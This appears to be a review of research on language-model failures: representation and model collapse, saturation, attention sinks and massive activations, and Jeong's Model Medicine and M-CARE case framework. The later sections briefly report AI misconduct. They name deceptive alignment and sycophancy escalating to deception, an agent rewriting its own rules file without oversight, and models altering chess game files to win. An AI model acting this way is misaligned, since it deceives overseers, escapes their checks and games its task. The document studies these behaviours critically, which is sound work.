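Wang found that effective rank can rise when a model gets worse, although researchers expect it to fall. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B normally in some runs and repeatedly on only eight examples in others. Compared with normal training, the repetition raised loss on unseen text by 75%, but it also raised effective rank from 175 to 329 in the version with squares. In another set of runs, with weight updates 15 times larger than normal, loss rose by about 25% and effective rank fell in the version without squares, measured around the average. Using only a fall in rank as a warning sign would therefore have made the worst model appear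 the healthiest.

Wang then built a monitor that tracked five internal measurements and raised an alarm if any moved too far in either direction. It detected all the damaged runs, and the direction of change helped identify the kind of damage. But it also raised false alarms on all three healthy runs, and in eight of nine comparisons it warned no earlier than a simple check of the loss. These results, from one small model, suggest that internal measurements may be more useful for identifying a type of failure than for detecting it early.

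Low rank might instead affect how well a model learns new tasks. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned on general instructions, mathematics, coding and safety in turn. Its effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of the maximum, while its score on the task it was being trained for rose from 54.2 to 70.1. But after a short period of training on an unfamiliar task, the original model scored 71.0 and the final one 60.7. The paper concludes that collapse predicts that a model will have difficulty learning later tasks. Because rank fell at every stage, the stage-by-stage figures cannot separate the effect of low rank from other effects of repeated fine-tuning.

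*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train small models to operate websites. In one set of three models, the starting model succeeded on 20% of tasks and had an effective rank of 6.9 in a late layer. A version that improved to 42% had a rank of 7.1, and one that declined to 12% had a rank of 3.2. Models trained with still larger weight updates failed completely, although their rank remained high. The researchers grafted parts of one network into another and traced the partial failure to a single pathway, but they could not localise the complete failure. The grafting shows where the low-rank models were damaged, but it does not establish that low rank itself, rather than some other change in that pathway, caused the errors.

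### Mode collapse: too little variety in the output

Mode collapse is a lack of variety in a model's output. A user who asks a chatbot for many short stories may find a heroine called Elara in story after story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) links that name with Gemma and "Elias" with other models.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as outputs that are more alike, on average, than those in a target set, such as stories written by people. Some models are too varied by the same standard. One proposed cause of mode collapse is the human ratings used in fine-tuning. Raters tend to prefer conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct, so training on their ratings rewards the most typical answer.

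Detecting mode collapse takes only a large enough sample of outputs, but detecting representation collapse requires access to the network's activations. One can occur without the other. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models gave the same answer every time they were asked for a random draw, but could correctly describe the distribution they were meant to sample. For example, a model might always "roll" a 4 but correctly state that each face of a die has a one-in-six chance, so its representations still distinguish the faces.

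Effective rank and output variety may also fall together. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered both, but they did not show that one change caused the other.

### Model collapse: eight definitions

Model collapse can occur over successive generations of models, when a developer trains the first model on real data and each later model on the output of the one before. Each later model learns from only a sample of that output, so rare cases can disappear. If the sample from one generation happens to include no very tall people, the next generation has no examples of them to learn from.

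Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse:

1. Error on real data rises catastrophically.
2. Error on real data rises at all, compared with training on real data alone.
3. Error on real data grows without limit over the generations.
4. The variety of the output shrinks towards zero.
5. The usual relationship between the amount of training data and performance changes.
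6. Whole types of real data disappear or blend together, which some papers call mode collapse.
7. Rare cases disappear.
8. The models produce data unlike anything in the original, which the researchers call hallucinated data.

As with COMPAS, the choice of definition can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this model collapse, because they counted any increase in error. Another group concluded from the same graph that the models had avoided collapse, because the error had not kept growing.

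A single paper can also use more than one definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a study that introduced model collapse as the loss of rare cases, followed by the blending of different types of data. In one of its language model experiments, the error rose, then fell partway back and levelled off. The study still called this model collapse because later generations of the model produced text that the original would never have produced.

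Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions often come from experiments that unrealistically discard all earlier data after each generation. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also finds that collapse is avoidable. In its mathematical analysis, a model trained only on synthetic data does not collapse if the models that supply its data have stable sources themselves.

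Researchers have not settled on one definition since. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds another, under which a model collapses if its parameters are almost certain to end up some distance from the true ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) uses two of the eight existing definitions, unlimited growth in error and vanishing variety. A model could meet either without the other. For example, its outputs can all become nearly identical while its error stays within a fixed limit.

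## Activation saturation and other extreme values inside the network

Researchers detect representation collapse by comparing how a network encodes many inputs. A single unit can also be in an abnormal state. A unit is saturated when its activation is so close to a limit that changing its input hardly changes its output. Saturation matters mainly during training, because a saturated unit passes back almost none of the signal used to adjust the weights.

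### How saturation blocks learning

A unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total. Many early networks used the sigmoid function, which turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The slope of this curve is s(1 − s), and it measures how strongly a small change in the input affects the output. At x = 0, the output is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At x = 5, the output is about 0.993 and the slope is only about 0.0066.

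To work out how each weight contributed to an error, the training procedure moves back through the layers from the output. At each layer it multiplies the signal by the slopes of the units and the weights between them. Fleuret notes in the lecture slides *Parameter initialization* that the signal shrinks exponentially with depth if the units are saturated. If the weights are all 1, four sigmoid units in a row at x = 5 reduce it to 0.0066⁴, or about two billionths, of its original size. The weights in the early layers then hardly change, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. It can also occur without saturation, since even four sigmoid units at their steepest point pass back only 0.4% of the signal.

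Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, watched saturation develop in networks that learned to recognise shapes such as triangles and ellipses. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers (layers between input and output), the activations in the last hidden layer quickly fell to almost 0 and began to recover only around the hundredth round of training. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggested that the early layers, whose weights start out random, at first supplied nothing useful, so training pushed the last hidden layer's activations towards 0, where they would not affect the output. Because 0 is the lower limit of a sigmoid unit's output, the layer got stuck there.

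The hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, is steepest at an output of 0 and avoided this problem. But networks that used it saturated in a different way, from the first layer upwards, and Glorot and Bengio could not explain why. They proposed drawing the starting weights from a range that depends on the sizes of the neighbouring layers. At the start of training, each layer then preserved about 80% of the variance in the previous layer's activations, compared with 50% under the usual method.

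Later designs reduced the problem further. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs 0 for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged, so its output has no upper limit and its slope is 1 for every positive input. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, found that deep networks of these units could reach their best performance on large labelled datasets without the separate pre-training stage that earlier deep networks had relied on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the design of the Llama models, which many other open language models follow. The Llama design uses a smooth variant of the ReLU, rescales each token's representation before every attention or feed-forward step, and has skip connections, which give the learning signal a route around saturated units.

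### Units that never activate

When the input to a ReLU is negative, its output and slope are both 0. Training therefore cannot adjust the weights of a unit whose input is negative for all the training data, and researchers call such a unit dead. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) called a unit dead if it never activated on a large and varied collection of text. In some layers of a model with 66 billion weights, more than 70% of the units met this definition.

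The test cannot distinguish a unit that will never activate from one that responds to something too rare to occur in the sample. For example, a unit that responds to Icelandic place names would look dead in a test on recipes. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of inactive units stayed inactive across all the examples of a task, so the count depends heavily on how much text the researchers use.

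*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a more flexible measure. It divides a unit's average activation by its layer's average and calls the unit dormant if the result is at or below a threshold, τ. In a layer that averages 2, a unit that averages 0.04 scores 0.02, so it is dormant if τ is 0.025 but not if τ is 0.01. The share of dormant units rose steadily as networks learned to play Atari games, which the paper interprets as a growing waste of capacity. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that a unit with low activation may still contribute to learning, especially in large modern networks. It instead measures the learning signal that reaches each unit. Resetting the units with the weakest signal restored much of the networks' learning activity.

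### Attention concentrated on one token

An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own weighted averages. For every token, a function called softmax turns the head's scores for the available tokens into positive weights that add up to 1. Attention entropy measures how widely the head spreads these weights:

attention entropy = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight on the j-th token. Four equal weights give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Low entropy is a form of saturation because the slope of each weight with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), as it is for the sigmoid. At a weight of 0.97, the slope is only 0.03.

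*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) found that very low attention entropy and unstable training tend to occur together. A single threshold for entropy that is too low would be hard to justify, because the maximum entropy depends on the length of the text. It is 1.39 for four tokens and 8.3 for 4,096. Some heads may also need low entropy to work, such as a head that always copies information from the previous word. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found low entropy in some layers of both ordinary transformers and a modified design that performed better.

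Researchers call a token an attention sink when many tokens concentrate their attention on it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a position that receives at least 1 − ε of the attention from every token in a chosen set. With ε = 0.1, for example, each of those tokens must give it at least 90% of its attention. Attention entropy can be low without a sink, as when ten tokens each attend almost entirely to a different token.

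In language models, the attention sink is usually the first token, whatever that token is. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of all attention, on average, in a standard model.

### Massive activations

The first token also often has a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for that layer's output. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of roughly 40,000 activations were massive. The massive ones always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

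Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how these values arise and how they can create a sink. One or two early layers produce the huge values, skip connections carry them through the middle of the network, and late layers cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In between, each rescaling step shrinks everything else in the affected token's representation. Suppose a representation has 4,096 dimensions, with one activation of 3,000 and the rest around 0.2. Rescaling turns these into about 64 and 0.004. Almost nothing specific to the word remains, so the next layer receives nearly identical input for all tokens with massive activations. Attention heads can use this constant pattern as a fixed target.

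A fixed target is useful because softmax weights must add up to 1, even when a head has nothing relevant to contribute. If a head puts 95% of its weight on a first token whose contribution is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the other tokens' representations, so the sink effectively turns the head off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes earlier work on a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

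### Removing them from a trained model

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations matter by changing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the computation continue. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Change | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
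|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so setting a handful of massive activations to zero destroyed the models' ability to answer. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The models also worked normally when the massive activations were fixed at their average values, so the values had to be large but did not have to vary with the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, which are constants that a network adds regardless of the input.

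The experiment shows that these trained models depend on massive activations, but not that every good language model needs them. Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model with explicit constants in its attention layers, and it performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations.

### Training models without sinks

Qiu and colleagues tested a different change on much larger models. They multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate, a sigmoid function with values between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the current token, so it can bring a head's output close to zero without a sink. In a model with 15 billion weights, attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over the layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate also lets attention layers compute more complex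 functions, so this improvement may not come from removing the sinks.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues separated sinks from massive activations by training models with 7 billion weights under different conditions. The table gives some of their results. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads with a sink.

| Training condition | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
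| Extra rescaling after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh, a bounded function, instead of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, dependent on the input | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate per head, independent of the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions with long preceding text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Perplexity barely changed, although the largest activation varied more than 200-fold. Sinks remained without very large activations when the researchers replaced rescaling with DynamicTanh, and activations reached their largest values when training on long texts removed most of the sinks. By contrast, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that blocking the step that creates massive activations in Llama 3 8B also eliminated its sinks. Both results can hold because massive activations can cause sinks in one trained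 model while another model forms sinks without them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) similarly concludes that no single mechanism explains sinks in all architectures.

The results on gates also limit the claim that sinks are necessary, which does not hold for language models in general. Ran-Milo proves that sinks are necessary for ungated softmax attention on a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a softmax head puts weight on ordinary tokens when there is no trigger, it can output zero only by erasing their content, but then it cannot output their average when the trigger appears. When there is no trigger, it must therefore put nearly all its weight on a token with no content, which in this task is the first one. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must form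 a sink at some position. The proof does not apply to attention that replaces softmax with ReLU, because all the weights can then be zero, and Ran-Milo explicitly exempts gated attention.

Researchers still disagree about how to remove extreme values safely. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalisation (softmax or the rescaling step) eliminates these values but harms performance or stability, whereas gates reduce them without this harm. DynamicTanh did not cause this harm in experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, perhaps because it replaces the rescaling step with another function that limits the activations.

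### When an internal reading is a sign of disorder

Like a low effective rank, an extreme internal value should be judged against healthy models of the same architecture. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained the standard design with too low a learning rate, which makes each weight update too small, its sink ratio fell to 18.6% and its perplexity rose to 11.8. A low sink ratio was therefore a warning sign in the standard design, but the gated model was healthy at 6.4%. The same applies to saturation. Qiu and colleagues' gates produced many values close to 0, where a sigmoid is saturated. Restricting the gates to values between 0.5 and 1 removed more than half of the improvement in perplexity. A scan such as Jeong's Neural MRI, a tool for examining a model's internals, would have to account for these differences.

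A causal test is also necessary, because the same attention pattern can serve different functions. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in image models. Some contributed almost nothing and served as off switches, so setting their contribution to zero had little effect. Others sent the same information to many parts of the image, and setting their contribution to zero changed the model's final representations. Gates removed the off switches but increased the number of sinks that spread information. If correcting an unusual value makes the model worse, as in Llama 2, the value is doing something useful. But *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that loosening the rigid pattern that massive activations impose on a token improved performance on several tasks, which suggests that a useful feature can also have drawbacks.

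As with effective rank, a diagnosis requires evidence that the model behaves worse, which may happen only in some uses. Massive activations can be harmless until a developer quantises (rounds) the activations. If 256 evenly spaced levels cover the range from −2,600 to 2,600, they are about 20 apart, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. Sinks may similarly do harm that appears only with long texts. On long-text tasks, Qiu and colleagues' standard and gated models scored almost the same (79.5 and 79.8) at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in their training. After the researchers adapted both models to accept 128,000 tokens without further training, the standard model scored 31.7 at that length and the gated one 58.8. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the sinks adapted poorly to the change, but they have not shown that the sinks caused the gap.

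## Model Semiology and M-CARE: sorting failures by place of observation and by cause

It is hard to fix a false answer without knowing what produced it, or to interpret an unusual activation without knowing how the model behaves. Jihoon Jeong, who trained in medicine and biomedical engineering, published two papers in March 2026 that try to connect visible failures to their sources. *Model Medicine* sorts findings by where people observe them and calls the resulting vocabulary Model Semiology. *M-CARE* sorts 20 cases mainly by cause.

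A good practical argument for this work is that failures that look the same can need different fixes. Suppose two chatbots invent facts, one because its training text contained errors and the other because its system prompt requires a confident answer to every question. Users would make the same complaint about both, but only the first chatbot needs retraining. AI researchers also have an advantage over physicians, because they can copy a model, try a fix on one copy and compare it with the other.

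### The Semiological Matrix

Model Semiology classifies each finding as extrinsic (observed from outside the model) or intrinsic (observed from inside it), and as normal or pathological. These two distinctions form a table with four cells, which Jeong calls the Semiological Matrix.

| | Normal | Pathological |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | Correct answers, coherent reasoning, a suitable tone | Hallucination, harmful output, sycophancy, needless refusals |
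| Intrinsic | Activations in the expected range, attention that suits the task | Representation collapse, activation saturation, dead units |

Medicine instead separates symptoms, which the patient reports, from signs, which others can observe. If a patient with a brain tumour complains of headaches, walks unsteadily and has a mass visible on a scan, the headaches are a symptom and the other two findings are signs. Under Jeong's division, the complaint and the unsteady walk would both be extrinsic, and only the mass would be intrinsic. The closest thing a chatbot has to a medical symptom may be a statement about itself, such as "I am losing track of this conversation", but this is also extrinsic because it is an output.

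Jeong draws two inferences from the matrix:

- If a model misbehaves but its internal workings look normal, the problem probably comes from the Shell, such as a bad system prompt.
- If its internal workings look abnormal but it behaves well, it has a latent condition that may cause symptoms later.

### What a clean scan can show

The inference about the Shell depends on how many Core faults a scan can detect. Imagine 1,000 misbehaving models, half with a fault in the Core and half with a fault in the Shell. A scan detects 40% of the Core faults and never raises a false alarm. It therefore flags 200 models and passes the other 800, of which 500 have Shell faults and 300 have Core faults that the scan missed. The chance that a model with a clean scan has a Core fault is

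300 / (300 + 500) = 37.5%

The clean scan has lowered the chance of a Core fault only from 50% to 37.5%, which is weak grounds for ruling out retraining. The 40% detection rate is just an illustration, as Jeong reports none. A scan that detected 90% of Core faults would lower the chance to about 9%. False alarms would make a clean scan less informative. If the scan with the 40% detection rate also flagged a fifth of the models with Shell faults, the chance of a Core fault after a clean scan would be about 43%.

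Jeong says that a Core and a Shell that are each sound alone might produce biased output when combined. A bad system prompt can also cause unusual activations, so an abnormal scan does not prove that the weights are at fault.

The boundary between Core and Shell is not always clear either. Jeong counts quantisation as part of the "Hardware Shell", although it changes the model's weights by rounding them. He also gives an agent's gradual rewriting of its own instructions as an example of an intrinsic-pathological finding, but those instructions belong to the Shell, and a scan of the weights would not detect the change.

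An engineer can often test for a Shell fault more directly by removing the system prompt and repeating the question. If the fault disappears, the prompt contributed to it. Jeong later used this kind of comparison in his experiments.

Inferring a latent condition from an internal finding requires evidence that the finding leads to harm. Doctors treat high blood pressure in people who feel well because long-term studies have linked it to strokes. Comparable evidence is missing for many internal findings in AI models. For example, Jeong lists dead units as pathological, but they are common in some layers of at least one large language model.

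### Neural MRI

Jeong's Neural MRI is a free program that combines existing research methods. It has five modes named after types of brain scan:

- T1 shows the architecture, such as the number of layers.
- T2 gives statistics on the weights.
- fMRI records activations while the model processes a prompt.
- DTI disturbs activations in different places to find which ones affect the output.
- FLAIR looks for anomalies, such as neighbouring layers with almost identical representations.

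Jeong first scanned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to establish what a healthy scan looks like. The program rated the weights "Warning" and two other modes "Notable", but Jeong judged all three results ordinary for this kind of model. He then compared Gemma with small models from the Llama and Qwen families. Gemma's activity was spread across all its layers, while Llama's was concentrated in the first two. Either would look abnormal if the other were the standard, so Jeong recommends comparing a model with its own earlier state or with close relatives.

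He followed this advice in a test of instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. He gave the original and tuned versions of each model the prompt "The capital of France is" and disturbed one component at a time. The original Gemma kept its prediction in all 30 trials, but the tuned version changed it in 8 of 24. Tuning reduced the number of changes from 4 to 2 in Llama and left it at 3 in Qwen.

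Jeong proposes that tuning strengthens a weak circuit (a group of components that work together), barely affects a strong one, and creates a fragile new one if the original model has none for the task. He concludes that a scan can predict the effects of tuning. He derived this rule from the six models it explains, so it needs to be tested on others. His account of Gemma is also hard to reconcile with his earlier results. He says the original model had no circuit for recalling the capital, but he had already traced country-specific knowledge to its late layers.

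Jeong says Neural MRI alone cannot diagnose a model. It also works only on models with up to about 8 billion weights. A full diagnosis would require information on the model's behaviour, its Shell, the interaction between Core and Shell, and changes over time. As of March 2026, he had designed a test of behaviour but had no systematic tools for the other three.

### Five syndromes

Jeong names five core syndromes:

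- **Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome:** instructions pull against the model's own tendencies. The criteria require this conflict, inconsistent internal reasoning, uneven compliance with different kinds of instruction, and measurably worse performance.
- **Cogitative Cascade Disorder:** performance declines gradually as resources run out, then changes abruptly. The diagnosis requires an identifiable tipping point, a description of the behaviour after it, and a worse outcome than a steady decline would have produced.
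- **Deceptive Alignment Syndrome:** a model behaves well during testing but pursues other goals in use.
- **Sycophancy-to-Subterfuge Spectrum Disorder:** behaviour ranges from mild flattery to active deception.
- **Canalization Rigidity Disorder:** a model is so fixed in its behaviour that it cannot adapt to its situation.

The paper gives specific criteria for only the first two of the five syndromes, but Jeong describes a common format for all five, inspired by DSM-III. It includes required and supporting features, exclusions, evidence of impairment, and other syndromes to rule out. The exclusions would matter for a model that deceives its users, since such a model could fit both Deceptive Alignment Syndrome and the severe end of the sycophancy spectrum.

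He also defines Shell Drift Syndrome, based on an agent called Hazel_OC that could edit a file describing its own personality and rules. The file changed 14 times in 30 days, and the agent made 12 of the changes itself, including deleting the phrase "eager to please". The syndrome requires that an agent can freely edit its Shell, that it makes the changes itself, that they build up in one direction, and that its operators are not monitoring them. The last condition means that the criteria describe a failure of supervision as well as a change in the agent, since the same edits would no longer count as the syndrome if someone started checking the file.

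### Mistral 7B: from disorder to trait

Jeong's first formal case was Mistral 7B, an open model. The data came from Agora-12, a simulation in which AI agents trade, negotiate and form alliances to survive. Jeong and his collaborators tested four models in different roles and circumstances, with 720 agents in all. Mistral survived 95% of the time as a citizen but only 15% as a merchant, and it kept making elaborate speeches as its resources ran out. Jeong initially diagnosed it with a form of Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome.

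Jeong later withdrew the diagnosis because Agora-12 was a stress test. A cardiologist would not diagnose heart disease solely from an irregular heartbeat during hard exercise on a treadmill. Jeong reclassified Mistral's role sensitivity as a trait and noted when it might become a problem. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) calls the original diagnosis premature.

Jeong measures this sensitivity with the Persona Sensitivity Index, which he defines as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates across roles. A range from 15% to 95% gives a difference of 80 percentage points, and no difference can exceed 100. Yet he gives Mistral a score of 950 without explaining the scale.

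*Model Medicine* also gives two different lists of the four conditions under which a trait counts as a disorder. The second follows the DSM-5 criteria for personality disorders.

| In the discussion of Mistral | In the section on temperament |
|---|---|
| Impairment exceeds a threshold | The pattern measurably worsens performance |
| The pattern persists outside the situation that triggered it | The pattern appears in many different contexts |
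| The model does not recover when the stress ends | The model cannot adjust the pattern to the situation |
| The pattern departs from the model's own baseline | The pattern harms users, systems or other agents |

The choice of list can change the diagnosis. Suppose a model has given dangerous medical advice in every setting since its release, whatever its instructions. It could have a disorder under the temperament list but not under the Mistral list, because it has never behaved differently. An update that permanently makes a model worse at writing sonnets could meet the Mistral list's criteria, but it would not meet the temperament list's criteria if it affected nothing else and harmed nobody.

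The reclassification is also incomplete. Later in *Model Medicine*, Jeong still names Mistral as the index case for Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, the case that first defined it. His prototype for Canalization Rigidity Disorder is Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model whose rigidity he describes as apparently functional. Neither model is a confirmed case of the disorder it illustrates.

A disorder is easier to define if researchers know the normal range. In *MTI*, Jeong profiles ten small models as a first baseline. The profiles cover sensitivity to changes in circumstances, compliance with instructions, attention to social relations, and performance under stress. One test of compliance measured how often a model abandoned its stated opinion over five rounds of increasing pressure, and the results ranged from never to always. This range among ordinary models suggests that yielding to pressure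 is too common to count as a disorder on its own. But the largest of the ten had 9 billion weights, so the profiles may not show what is normal for larger models.

### The M-CARE case report

M-CARE is a standard format for case reports, adapted from a 2013 guideline for physicians. Jeong argues that a common format lets researchers compare cases, notice patterns and eventually classify them. For instance, physicians first recognised AIDS from reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men.

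A report has 13 sections:

1. identification of the model and its Shell
2. the concern that prompted the report
3. a summary of what happened
4. how the observations were made
5. the model's history
6. examination findings
7. the diagnosis
8. alternative diagnoses
9. an assessment on four axes
10. possible treatments
11. the model's own account
12. the expected course
13. plans for follow-up

The examination section separates findings about the model's natural tendencies, its behaviour, its Shell and the mechanism that connects them, so readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing. The model's own account may be wrong, but Jeong includes it because how a model responds to its diagnosis may be informative.

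Like DSM-III, M-CARE uses axes to record different kinds of information separately. Axis I describes the Core's usual tendencies, Axis II the instructions, Axis III whether the two agree, and Axis IV the wider context. If a cooperative model were told to compete in a simple game, an assessor would record its cooperative tendency on Axis I, the instruction to compete on Axis II, the conflict between them on Axis III, and the game on Axis IV.

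### Two scales of "assertion levels"

Every M-CARE report also has a Diagnostic Assertion Level. *Model Medicine* defines three levels and *M-CARE* defines four, and the level numbers have different meanings in the two papers.

| Level | *Model Medicine* | *M-CARE* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerability: seen in a controlled experiment | Self-report, anecdote or uncontrolled observation |
| 2 | Provisional disorder: seen in limited real use | Structured observation with partial controls |
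| 3 | Confirmed disorder: seen in unrestricted use, with impairment and harm | Controlled experiment, repeated by the same group |
| 4 | None | Controlled experiment, repeated by an independent group |

The original scale, in *Model Medicine*, measures how close the observation was to everyday use, while the later one, in *M-CARE*, measures the strength of the evidence. A well-run laboratory experiment is therefore Level 1 in *Model Medicine* and Level 3 in *M-CARE*. An agent's own report of harmful behaviour in everyday use is Level 1 in *M-CARE*, but might support a Level 3 diagnosis in *Model Medicine* if others confirmed the harm.

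Evidence and everyday relevance are both useful to record. An experiment can establish that an instruction changes a model's behaviour without showing that the change ever affects users. Separate scores would make this clear, whereas "Level 3" is ambiguous unless the report names the scale.

### Five categories, mostly based on cause

Jeong wanted to classify failures by mechanism rather than appearance, as Virchow did with disease. He divided the 20 cases into five categories. The first involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning that uses human ratings of a model's answers.

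| Category | Proposed cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Performance Artifacts | Training rewards a model for seeming competent or agreeable | 7 | An agent never asks what an unclear instruction means |
| Shell-Core Override Pathology | Instructions suppress or reverse the model's usual behaviour | 4 | A model playing a merchant ignores 540 signals that contradict its story |
| Context and Memory Conditions | The model misjudges what it knows or remembers | 2 | An agent stays confident as it loses earlier context |
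| Core Identity and Plasticity | Models differ in how easily their behaviour changes | 3 | A Llama model behaves differently in English and Korean |
| Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions | No single cause | 5 | Models told to win at chess alter the game's files |

The counts add up to 21 because one case, Shell Rigidity Syndrome, belongs to two categories. In that case an agent followed its instructions so closely that satisfaction with its work fell by 18%. Jeong attributes the behaviour both to RLHF, which rewarded obedience, and to instructions that suppressed the agent's judgement.

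The last two categories don't really group disorders by a shared cause. Jeong says the variation in Core Identity and Plasticity is not necessarily pathological, and the final category includes lessons about method, such as the reclassification of Mistral. A model that invents a fact because its training data were wrong also has no obvious category, although Jeong uses this example to argue for classifying failures by cause. On his project page, Jeong illustrates Model Semiology with hallucination, bias, representation collapse and activation saturation, but none of the 20 cases has any of these as its main diagnosis.

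In many cases, the proposed cause is inferred from behaviour, as with Clarification Aversion Syndrome. Over 30 days, the agent Hazel_OC received 312 instructions, of which 76 were ambiguous. It asked no questions about the ambiguous ones and interpreted only 54% of them correctly. Jeong attributes this to RLHF, on the theory that training penalised signs of uncertainty. After someone added an instruction to ask for clarification, the agent made no mistakes that needed rework over the next ten days.

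That result suggests that the new instruction helped, but it does not show that RLHF caused the problem. The original instructions may not have told the agent when to ask. Comparing the same model before and after RLHF, with identical instructions, would be a better test. M-CARE had not yet combined a case report with a Neural MRI scan, which Jeong lists as future work.

### A competitive instruction in the Trust Game

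The strongest evidence in *M-CARE* concerns the effect of instructions. Jeong had two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 play the Trust Game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other earns nothing.

In ten matches, one copy received the instruction "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other an instruction to play carefully and never lose. In another ten, neither copy had such an instruction. The cooperation rate was about 95% without the instructions and 20% with them. Neither instruction mentioned defecting. Jeong calls the change Shell-Induced Behavioral Override, or SIBO.

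The aggressive player won six of its ten matches, up from one of ten without instructions. But the two players together earned only 2 points in a round when both defected, and 6 when both cooperated. Jeong compares this to harm caused by medical treatment, because the instructions changed the behaviour as intended but made the joint result worse.

Further matches suggest that cooperation is a common default, but not universal. Two copies of Claude Sonnet, a larger model, always cooperated when they had no competitive instructions, as did two copies of Mistral 7B. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B cooperated with each other in only 52.8% of rounds. When an aggressive Haiku played an uninstructed Sonnet, both cooperated in 46 rounds and both defected in 56, and Sonnet never defected first.

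The experiment supports the claim that instructions alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. It is less clear that the change is a disorder, because a model told to win may have followed its instructions correctly, and a user who wanted a competitive opponent might be satisfied. The experiment also had no matches with neutral instructions of similar length, so it cannot separate the effect of competitive wording from that of adding any instruction.

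The result also complicates Jeong's account of Haiku. In Agora-12, Haiku hardly responded to changes of role, and he classified it as highly resistant to its Shell. In the Trust Game, a short instruction reversed its usual behaviour. Jeong explains that models may resist instructions in complex settings but follow them when there are only two choices. If so, how readily a model follows instructions depends partly on the task, and a score from one game does not apply to the model in general.

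### One index for five games

Jeong tested the effect of instructions in four more games and gave each a SIBO Index from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete reversal). In Avalon, some players secretly sabotage the group's quests, and in Codenames, one player gives clues that link several words. The table compares the published index with the simple difference between the two conditions.

| Game | What Jeong measured | Without instruction | With instruction | Simple difference | Published index |
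|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game | Cooperation rate | 95% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Poker | Mix of actions | Varies by action | Varies by strategy | Not comparable | 0.65 |
| Avalon | First sabotage, as a fraction of the game | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
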